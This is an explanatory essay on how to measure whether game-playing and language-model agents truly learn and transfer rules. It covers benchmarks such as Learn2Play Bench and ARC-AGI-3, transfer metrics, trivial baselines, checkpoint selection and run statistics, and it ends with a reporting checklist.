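Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the same instance was repeated but ranked second to last when the instances changed. Qwen 3.8 Max went from last to first. Testing only on repeated instances would have ranked these models almost in reverse order. The likely reason is that an agent can improve on a repeated instance by remembering which moves worked, like the Procgen agents that played their levels in a fixed order.

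Logs of individual games fit this explanation. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. In one run of a game about choosing dishes for a king, the much weaker GPT-5 Mini kept picking dishes by their position on the menu.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking. Each game had only three independent trials, and Qwen's rise of 0.41 could easily be chance. An agent that plays well from the first episode may also get a low slope because it has less room to improve. This may have happened to GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. Its slope on repeated instances was 2.51, compared with 3.72 in OpenCode, the software used for the models in the table, but its average score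 across all 20 games was higher (54.8 against 41.1).

A simpler control confirms that the agents were learning from experience. Li and colleagues ran some agents without any memory of earlier episodes. Between the early and late episodes, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1. When the same models could read full records of their earlier games, they gained 16.9 and 11.4 points, respectively.

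The results also depend on what the agent writes down. With Kimi K3, keeping the raw record worked better than any method that condenses experience into lessons, but with Claude Opus 5 the results were mixed. In one run of a game about combining ingredients into gems, a condensing method turned a single failure into a rule against many untried combinations, including one that would have worked, and the agent carried this false rule from episode to episode.

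An agent may also learn the right rule and still play badly. In a game about an inn with haunted rooms, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which guests must avoid which rooms, but then gave each arriving guest the first suitable room, which left no safe room for a later guest. In the next episode it planned ahead. A low score in the earlier episode would have been poor evidence that the model had not learned the rule.

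College students played the same games, with 21 to 30 people per game. The best human peak score in each game averaged 84.3 across the games, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model run with OpenCode. This comparison favours people because it counts only the best player in each game. After a bad episode, strong human players set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents were also more likely to repeat much the same sequence of actions.

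### What the model already knew

Given a written description of the robot's corridor, a language-model agent will probably pull the lever on its first attempt, because levers open doors in many of the stories and puzzles in its pretraining text. If the experimenter trains this agent in the corridor and then changes the wall from grey to blue, its success is almost no evidence that it learned the rule there, because it would have pulled the lever without that training.

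The main reason for inventing rules is that, as Li and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether an agent that improves at a familiar task learned something or only recovered what it already knew from pretraining, its first round of training on text. They raise this worry about an earlier benchmark built on published text adventures. It also applies to Sokoban, a well-known puzzle. Renaming Sokoban's moves tests whether a model follows the prompt, but a model that passes may understand the puzzle from something it read.

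The lunch-stealing rule avoids the problem by making prior knowledge misleading. An agent that relies on what it has read about offices will work hard and fail to advance. If it is stealing lunches a few episodes later, it must have learned to do so from the feedback.

But a rule that contradicts common sense is harder to learn, because the agent must first give up an expectation. A model with strong expectations about offices might learn the lunch rule slowly for that reason alone, just as misleading pictures slowed Dubey and colleagues' human players. Prior knowledge helps or hinders a model less when the rules involve meaningless symbols, like Pan's rows of ones and zeros, but such rules also have less in common with the tasks people give to agents. An experimenter could estimate how much prior knowledge contributes by comparing learning speed across three versions of one game, with a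 sensible rule, an arbitrary rule and a rule that contradicts common sense.

The score before any feedback also shows what the agent had already learned, much like the starting points in Chu and colleagues' experiments.

An invented game is no longer unfamiliar to a later model if it appears in that model's training data. Some benchmarks also can't distinguish training on the test set from training on the training set.

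### ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, give the agent even less information, with no instructions and no stated objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The agent has to take actions in an abstract, turn-based game and work out from their effects how the game works and what counts as winning. The games assume only elementary knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps some games hidden so that nobody can train a model on them.

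When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the news site The Decoder. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The most recent scores, from December 2026, are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

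| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

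Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the adapter for the 99.9%, which is partly right. OpenAI found in July that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations had tripled the scores of the earlier GPT-5.6 (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). But the headline goes too far, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness only six months after every leading model had scored below 1%.

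The gap between the standard and adapter scores helps distinguish failing to learn a rule from forgetting it. An agent may work out on one turn that a certain tile opens a gate, lose that conclusion before the next turn and bump into the gate again. Its score would suggest that it never understood the tile. The adapter makes such forgetting less likely. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.4% at medium reasoning effort and 98.6% at maximum effort with the adapter, compared with 38.6% and 62.7% with the standard harness. Extra reasoning therefore made a large difference only with the standard harness, which discards most of that reasoning. This suggests that much of the standard score reflects how well the agent takes notes. The harness also mattered in Learn2Play Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol's average peak score rose from 57.0 with OpenCode to 74.3 with Codex.

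ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly an agent can learn new rules, not whether it keeps a rule when the surface changes. It doesn't pair each game with a second version that has the same mechanics and new artwork, but an experimenter could redraw a game after an agent solves it and count how many actions the agent needs the second time.

GPT-6 Astra would be a good subject for this test because it leaves a written record of what it has learned. ARC Prize found that it described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to track the game and plan its moves. The Schema Network also planned with explicit rules, but its designers had built in the form those rules took.

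## When is a measured transfer gain misleading?

Suppose an agent solves a game, an experimenter redraws it, and the agent then needs only half as many actions. The gain may come from transfer, but it may also arise because the new artwork is clearer, because the agent has got used to the controls, or because the experimenter tried ten redrawings and published the best result. Interpreting the gain requires knowing what the experimenter compared it with and how they chose the test.

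### Two learning curves without a clear winner

When an agent can train further in the new environment, the result is a learning curve rather than a single score. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe five ways to compare that curve with the curve of an agent that starts from scratch. The jumpstart is the difference in score before any training in the new environment. Final performance is the score once learning has levelled off. Total reward is the area under the curve. The transfer ratio puts the difference in area on a relative scale:

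r = (area with transfer − area without transfer) / area without transfer.

Time to threshold is the amount of training an agent needs to reach a chosen score.

The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for three robots practising in a new corridor. X and Y are methods of reusing earlier training.

| Thousand steps in the new corridor | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
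| From scratch | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Method X | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Method Y | 10 | 40 | 75 | 85 | 90 |

X has the larger jumpstart (50 points against 10) and reaches 60% first. Y finishes 20 points higher and reaches 75% after 200,000 steps, which X never does. Adding up each row as a rough measure of area gives 200 for the robot that started from scratch, 315 for X and 300 for Y. X therefore has the higher transfer ratio, 0.575 against 0.50, even though it finished below the robot that started from scratch. If one more measurement at 500,000 steps found all three scores unchanged, Y would lead by 0.39 to 0.38.

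Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures because each one has a weakness. A jumpstart doesn't measure learning, a threshold can be arbitrary, and it's often hard to tell whether an agent has finished improving. The transfer ratio also depends on how the designers wrote the reward. In their example, the areas under the learning curves are 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, which gives a ratio of 1. If every episode gave one extra point whatever the agent did, both areas would grow by 500 over 500 episodes, and the ratio would fall to 0.5 with no change in behaviour.

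### The smaller gap can belong to the worse agent

Zero-shot tests compare only two scores, but these can also support conflicting conclusions. Suppose agents A and B play the same game before and after its visuals are changed, and a trivial policy that ignores the screen gets a score of 40 in both versions.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 90 | 50 |
| Test score | 60 | 45 |
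| Generalisation gap | 30 | 5 |
| Test score minus trivial score | 20 | 5 |
| Share of its gain over the trivial policy that it keeps | 40% | 50% |

The last row is (test − trivial) / (training − trivial), which is 20/50 for A and 5/10 for B. B has the smaller gap and keeps a larger share of what it learned, but it learned very little. A is the better choice for anyone who needs the repainted game played well.

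B's 50% is also sensitive to small errors because it is a share of a gain of only 10 points. If B's test score were two points lower or higher, the share would be 30% or 70%. The same change would move A's share only to 36% or 44%.

A method can shrink the gap between training and test scores by making an agent worse in training. If a new technique lowers agent A's training score from 90 to 70 and leaves its test score at 60, the gap falls by two thirds, but the agent does no better on the test. The extreme case in KAGE-Bench is the agents trained with cropped images, whose success rate in training was about 1% and so could hardly fall any further in testing.

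Kirk and colleagues see some value in such a technique, because another method might later restore the training score without widening the gap again. They also note that research benchmarks are often very different from the tasks people want to automate, so a high test score on a benchmark may not predict performance on those tasks well either. These are reasons to investigate a smaller gap, but an experimenter would still have to combine the two methods and show that the test score rises.

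### What does a policy score without looking?

A trivial baseline can greatly change how a score is interpreted. In KAGE-Bench, a policy that always holds down right and jump succeeds in 59% of episodes, and its generalisation gap is zero under any repainting because it ignores the picture.

Agents trained with a skeleton as their character had a success rate of 60%, which fell to 55% when the character was changed to a clown. The drop is small, but success rates alone can't show that the agents learned more than to hold down two buttons. Their returns do show this, averaging about −440 in training and −570 in the test, compared with about −5,000 for a policy that only holds down those buttons.

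Return can be a misleading substitute for success. In KAGE-Bench, a random policy never finishes a level, yet its return of about −3,900 is higher than that of the policy that finishes 59% of them. This happens because, under the default settings, each unit of new ground earns 0.2 points and each jump loses 10. Crossing the whole level therefore earns about 100 points, while jumping at all 500 steps loses 5,000. Distance can also mislead. With the picture filters, for example, agents lost most of their success but travelled almost as far.

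A good set of trivial policies includes random actions, the best single action repeated forever, and an agent trained with the screen masked. In CoinRun, an agent trained this way earned half of the maximum reward. Experimenters should run each policy on both the training and the test version, because a layout change can make a blind policy better or worse.

### Choosing with the test results in view

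An agent's performance rises and falls during training, so researchers must choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to report. KAGE-Bench reports the highest value each run reached on each measure, including those taken on the test version of the environment. It evaluates agents every 300 updates, about five times per run, using 128 episodes each time.

Taking the best of several noisy measurements inflates the result. Suppose an agent's true success rate in the test is 50% throughout training. If each measurement has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, the best of five will average about 55%. Real changes in the agent's skill during training inflate it further. The highest training score and the highest test score may also come from different checkpoints, so a row of the results can pair two scores that no single checkpoint achieved.

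Cherepanov and colleagues chose this method to find out whether a gap is avoidable in principle, and they describe the result as an upper envelope on transfer. This makes the failures they report more convincing, because if the best checkpoints under a hue shift average 1%, no other choice of checkpoints would average higher. But the same method makes a moderately good test score look better than it should.

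A comparison is misleading when only one method is reported by its best score during training. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found an example in a set of Atari tests with little training time. CURL's published score was the maximum of ten evaluations during training, while its rival DER was reported by its final score. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

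Another method, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a setting that did nothing and picking the best of eight identical versions. This alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported advantage.

Tuning can cause the same problem more slowly. A researcher who adjusts a learning rate, checks the agent's score on the test levels and adjusts the rate again is fitting the method to those levels, even if the agent never trains on them. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) describes a model that beat its rivals in the set of unseen environments used during development but lost to them in another unseen set. The suspected cause is that the design choices had overfitted to the first set. Such cases are probably common and rarely published, since researchers who get a poor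 test result naturally keep changing the model until the result improves.

The usual remedy is to tune on one set of environments and test on another. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), which covers agents that learn to work together, recommends a version proposed by Whiteson and colleagues in 2011, in which both sets come from the same larger collection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends final tests that differ from training in more than their random seeds. For example, an agent that manages a computer network should be tested on kinds of trouble it did not meet in training, such as link failures or sudden shifts in traffic.

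This isn't always possible. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that someone who wants to control one physical machine usually has no similar machines to tune on, and that reinforcement learning has no standard equivalent of cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out different parts of a dataset.

### Tests that favour one side

Choosing which changes to test can also favour one method. Suppose two agents each fail under 10 of 40 possible repaintings, and their failures are unrelated. If an experimenter builds a benchmark from the 10 repaintings that broke the first agent, the second will fail on only two or three of them and look about four times as robust, even though the two agents are equally fragile.

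KAGE-Bench carries some of this risk, because its designers chose the pairs after a pilot with a plain PPO agent and then tried data augmentation on a hard subset. That comparison reuses the plain agent's scores from the main results, so bad luck in those runs may have helped make the pairs look hard. Luck can't explain the largest improvements, such as the rise from 6% to 34% with seven look-alike shapes, where the standard errors are one or two points. A designer could avoid the problem by using several different agents to choose the changes, then retraining every agent with new seeds before comparing them.

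A transfer gain can also mislead when the training augmentation resembles the test. An agent that trained on images blended with photographs has already practised ignoring photographs, so a good score against video backgrounds is weak evidence that it will cope with an unfamiliar kind of change. Augmentation is still useful. If a robot's owners know that the lighting will vary, they should vary it in training. But the claim should then be that the agent handles the variation it trained for. A broader claim needs a test that changes something the augmentation did not. In KAGE-Bench, the red platforms were such a change, and the augmented agents did worse on them than agents trained without augmentation.

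A measured gain can also mislead when the methods compared received unequal effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a new method may look strong only because the older one received less tuning, less computing power, a smaller network or a poorer implementation. Differences in the amount of data matter too. In the comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, one side learned from eight times as many attempts per question.

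### Counting the earlier training

Suppose a robot trains for 100,000 steps in the grey corridor and then needs 50,000 more to master a blue one, while a robot that starts in the blue corridor needs 120,000. If the grey training had already been done, reusing it saves 70,000 steps. Otherwise, training in the grey corridor first takes 30,000 more steps in total than starting in the blue one.

Taylor and Stone distinguish two scenarios for measuring transfer. The target-task-time scenario counts only the training time on the new task, which suits an owner who already has a trained robot and wants to reuse it. The total-time scenario also counts the earlier training, which suits an engineer deciding whether to build an easier practice corridor. Most of the methods in their survey did not count the time spent on earlier training, even when a person had deliberately chosen that training to prepare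 the agent.

A comparison with equal total training would give the second robot 150,000 steps in the blue corridor. If the second robot then did better than the first, training in the grey corridor was a poor use of time, although the first robot may still have transferred something it learned there. For agents built on language models, nobody can realistically repeat the pretraining, so the best available control is usually the same model before the extra training.

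### Was the new version just as hard?

An agent can get the same score in the old and new environments and still have failed to transfer fully, if the new environment is easier. Suppose a robot gets through 80% of the old corridors and 80% of the new ones, where the lever is closer to the door. If a robot trained in the new corridors gets through 95% of them, the first robot is 15 points behind it there, even though its own score didn't drop. Comparing an agent with one trained on the new version, as Rusu and colleagues did for every Atari variant, also helps evaluators avoid blaming the agent for a low score when that version is simply hard.

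The other control for difficulty, making the game simpler as with the parked cars in Freeway, requires no extra training.

### How many training runs are enough?

Agarwal and colleagues studied how much chance alone can change a ranking. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a researcher with less computing power might have reported. Most published results on these games came from three or five runs. Reliable comparisons needed about 50 to 100 runs when they used the median score over games, a common summary at the time. Even then, two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by as much as 20%.

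They recommend the interquartile mean instead. To calculate it, a researcher pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Take these eight invented scores:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 8.9.

The ordinary mean is 1.5, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.55. It varies much less between sets of runs than the median, because it uses the middle half of the scores rather than only one or two.

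The interquartile mean can hide failures in transfer tests because it discards the lowest quarter of scores along with the highest. If an agent does well under most surface changes but fails under a quarter of them, the mean excludes the failures, which may be the most important result. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which would show these failures.

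A confidence interval shows how much a summary statistic might change with new training runs. The stratified bootstrap randomly draws from each game's existing runs, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the game started with. It then recalculates the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This worked well with about ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. To compare two methods, a researcher should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is real.

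When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to six methods on Procgen, many of the published improvements looked uncertain. They calculated the chance that the reportedly better method would beat its rival on a randomly chosen game. For several claims this was only 50% to 70%, and for one it was 40% to 50%, no better than chance. The measure ignores the size of the improvement, so a method that is slightly better on every game would still score close to 100%.

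Practice remains uneven, ranging in recent work from Pan's 20 agents of each kind to three trials per game in Learn2Play Bench.

### Levels and runs vary separately

Testing one agent on thousands of levels gives a precise measurement of that agent. It says little about the training method, because another random seed might have produced a different policy. Ignoring any luck that is specific to one agent on one level, the variance of an average test score is roughly

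σ²(runs) / R + σ²(levels) / L,

where R is the number of training runs and L the number of test levels. Suppose the agents' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run, and the levels' average scores have one of 20 points.

| Training runs | Test levels | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 11.0 |
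| 50 | 4 | 10.1 |

The standard error barely falls with ten times as many levels if there are five runs, or with ten times as many runs if there are only four levels. Treating the 1,000 scores summarized in the first row as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, about a seventh of the true figure.

A researcher who cares only about four particular repaintings can ignore the variation between levels, but a claim about repaintings in general has to include it. A handful of hand-made changes can't support a precise general claim. Agarwal and colleagues, working with whole games instead of levels, got much wider intervals when they resampled the 55 Atari games as well as the training runs.

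The measured gain also depends on which training levels happen to be drawn. If every run uses the same 200 levels, the interval doesn't include this variation, so it's better to draw a new set for each run.

### When training on the test questions hardly helps

A benchmark with separate training and test sets can still be uninformative about transfer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on four sets of questions, covering mathematics and medical exams. For each set, they trained one model on the training questions and another directly on the test questions, then gave both the test. They measured the difference with what they call the oracle performance gap:

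OPG = (score after training on test questions − score after training on training questions) / score after training on test questions.

The table gives the percentage of test questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Questions | Before this training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
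| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler (mixed mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Models that had seen the test questions in advance scored almost no better than models that had not. The difference also stayed below 2% with another training algorithm, another family of models and three further sets of questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good score on unseen questions is no longer enough to show that a model trained with reinforcement learning generalises.

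The result shows that these tests can't distinguish a model that has practised on the test from one that hasn't, but it doesn't show that the models memorised anything. A smaller model trained on the MATH test questions still got 35% of them wrong, so training on the test set clearly didn't produce the highest possible score.

Good generalisation would also produce a gap near zero. On HeadQA, training on other questions produced 98% of the improvement that came from training on the test itself. Similarly, agents trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones because they had learned to play levels of that kind. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because the smaller model gained only 2.4 points on MATH from either kind of training, which left little room for a difference to appear.

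Supervised fine-tuning produced much larger gaps, of up to 36%, which Chen and colleagues treat as the normal pattern. But almost all of the fine-tuned models scored lower than they had before training. The 7B model's score on MATH fell from 68.8% to 42.0% when it was fine-tuned on written solutions to the training questions, and to 64.2% when it was fine-tuned on the test questions instead. A gap between two models that training has made worse is a poor standard for judging generalisation.

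The error bars don't include the variation between training runs, because they come from asking each trained model the same questions ten times.

The study also tested the models on questions that differed more from their training, and one of these tests shows how leaving out a baseline can mislead. Chen and colleagues sorted mathematics questions into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. The 7B model trained on the hardest questions got 94.5% of the easiest ones right, while the one trained on the easiest got only 52.0% of the hardest. The researchers take this as evidence that skill transfers better from hard questions to easy ones than from easy to hard. But before this training, the 7B model already scored 95.5% on the easiest questions and 52.0% on the hardest. Neither training on the hardest questions nor training on the easiest improved the score at the opposite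 level, and the gap between the two scores mostly reflects the difficulty of the questions.

A follow-up with the smaller model gives better support for training on hard questions. The model averaged 69.0% across all levels before training, 72.0% after training on the easiest questions, and 78.5% after training on the hardest. However, the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the same test questions.

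In another test, they trained models on 2,000 similar problems and measured the improvement on groups of problems that were less and less like them. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group but lost 2.5 points on the least similar. The steady decline is believable, since the smaller model showed it too. The loss on the least similar group is less certain, because each group contained only 80 problems and 2.5 points is just two of them.

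Finally, the researchers replaced a rule of mathematics in each question with an invented one. One question might redefine the number of divisors so that 12 has five instead of six. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary questions to 41.2%. In the examples they examined, the model ignored the new rule and used the familiar one. But they report no score for the model before training, so reinforcement learning may not have caused this. Counting the wrong answers that would be right under the old rule, as in Lin and colleagues' fake environments, would show how much of the drop comes from ignoring the new rule rather than from harder calculations.

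### A reporting checklist

- State exactly what changed, whether the rules stayed the same, and how the test changes were selected.
- Give training and test scores for the same agents, with task success alongside return.
- Run random, constant-action and blind policies on both versions.
- Fix the checkpoint and all settings before looking at the final test, and say which data decided them.
- List anything in the training data or augmentation that resembles the test change.
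- Train a specialist on the test version to check that it is solvable and how hard it is.
- If agents train further, show the whole learning curves, include an agent trained from scratch, and say whether the comparison counts the earlier training.
- Give the number of training runs and the number of test levels separately, with an interval that covers whichever of them the claim generalises over.
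- Publish the score of every run on every test change, so that others can calculate a different summary.
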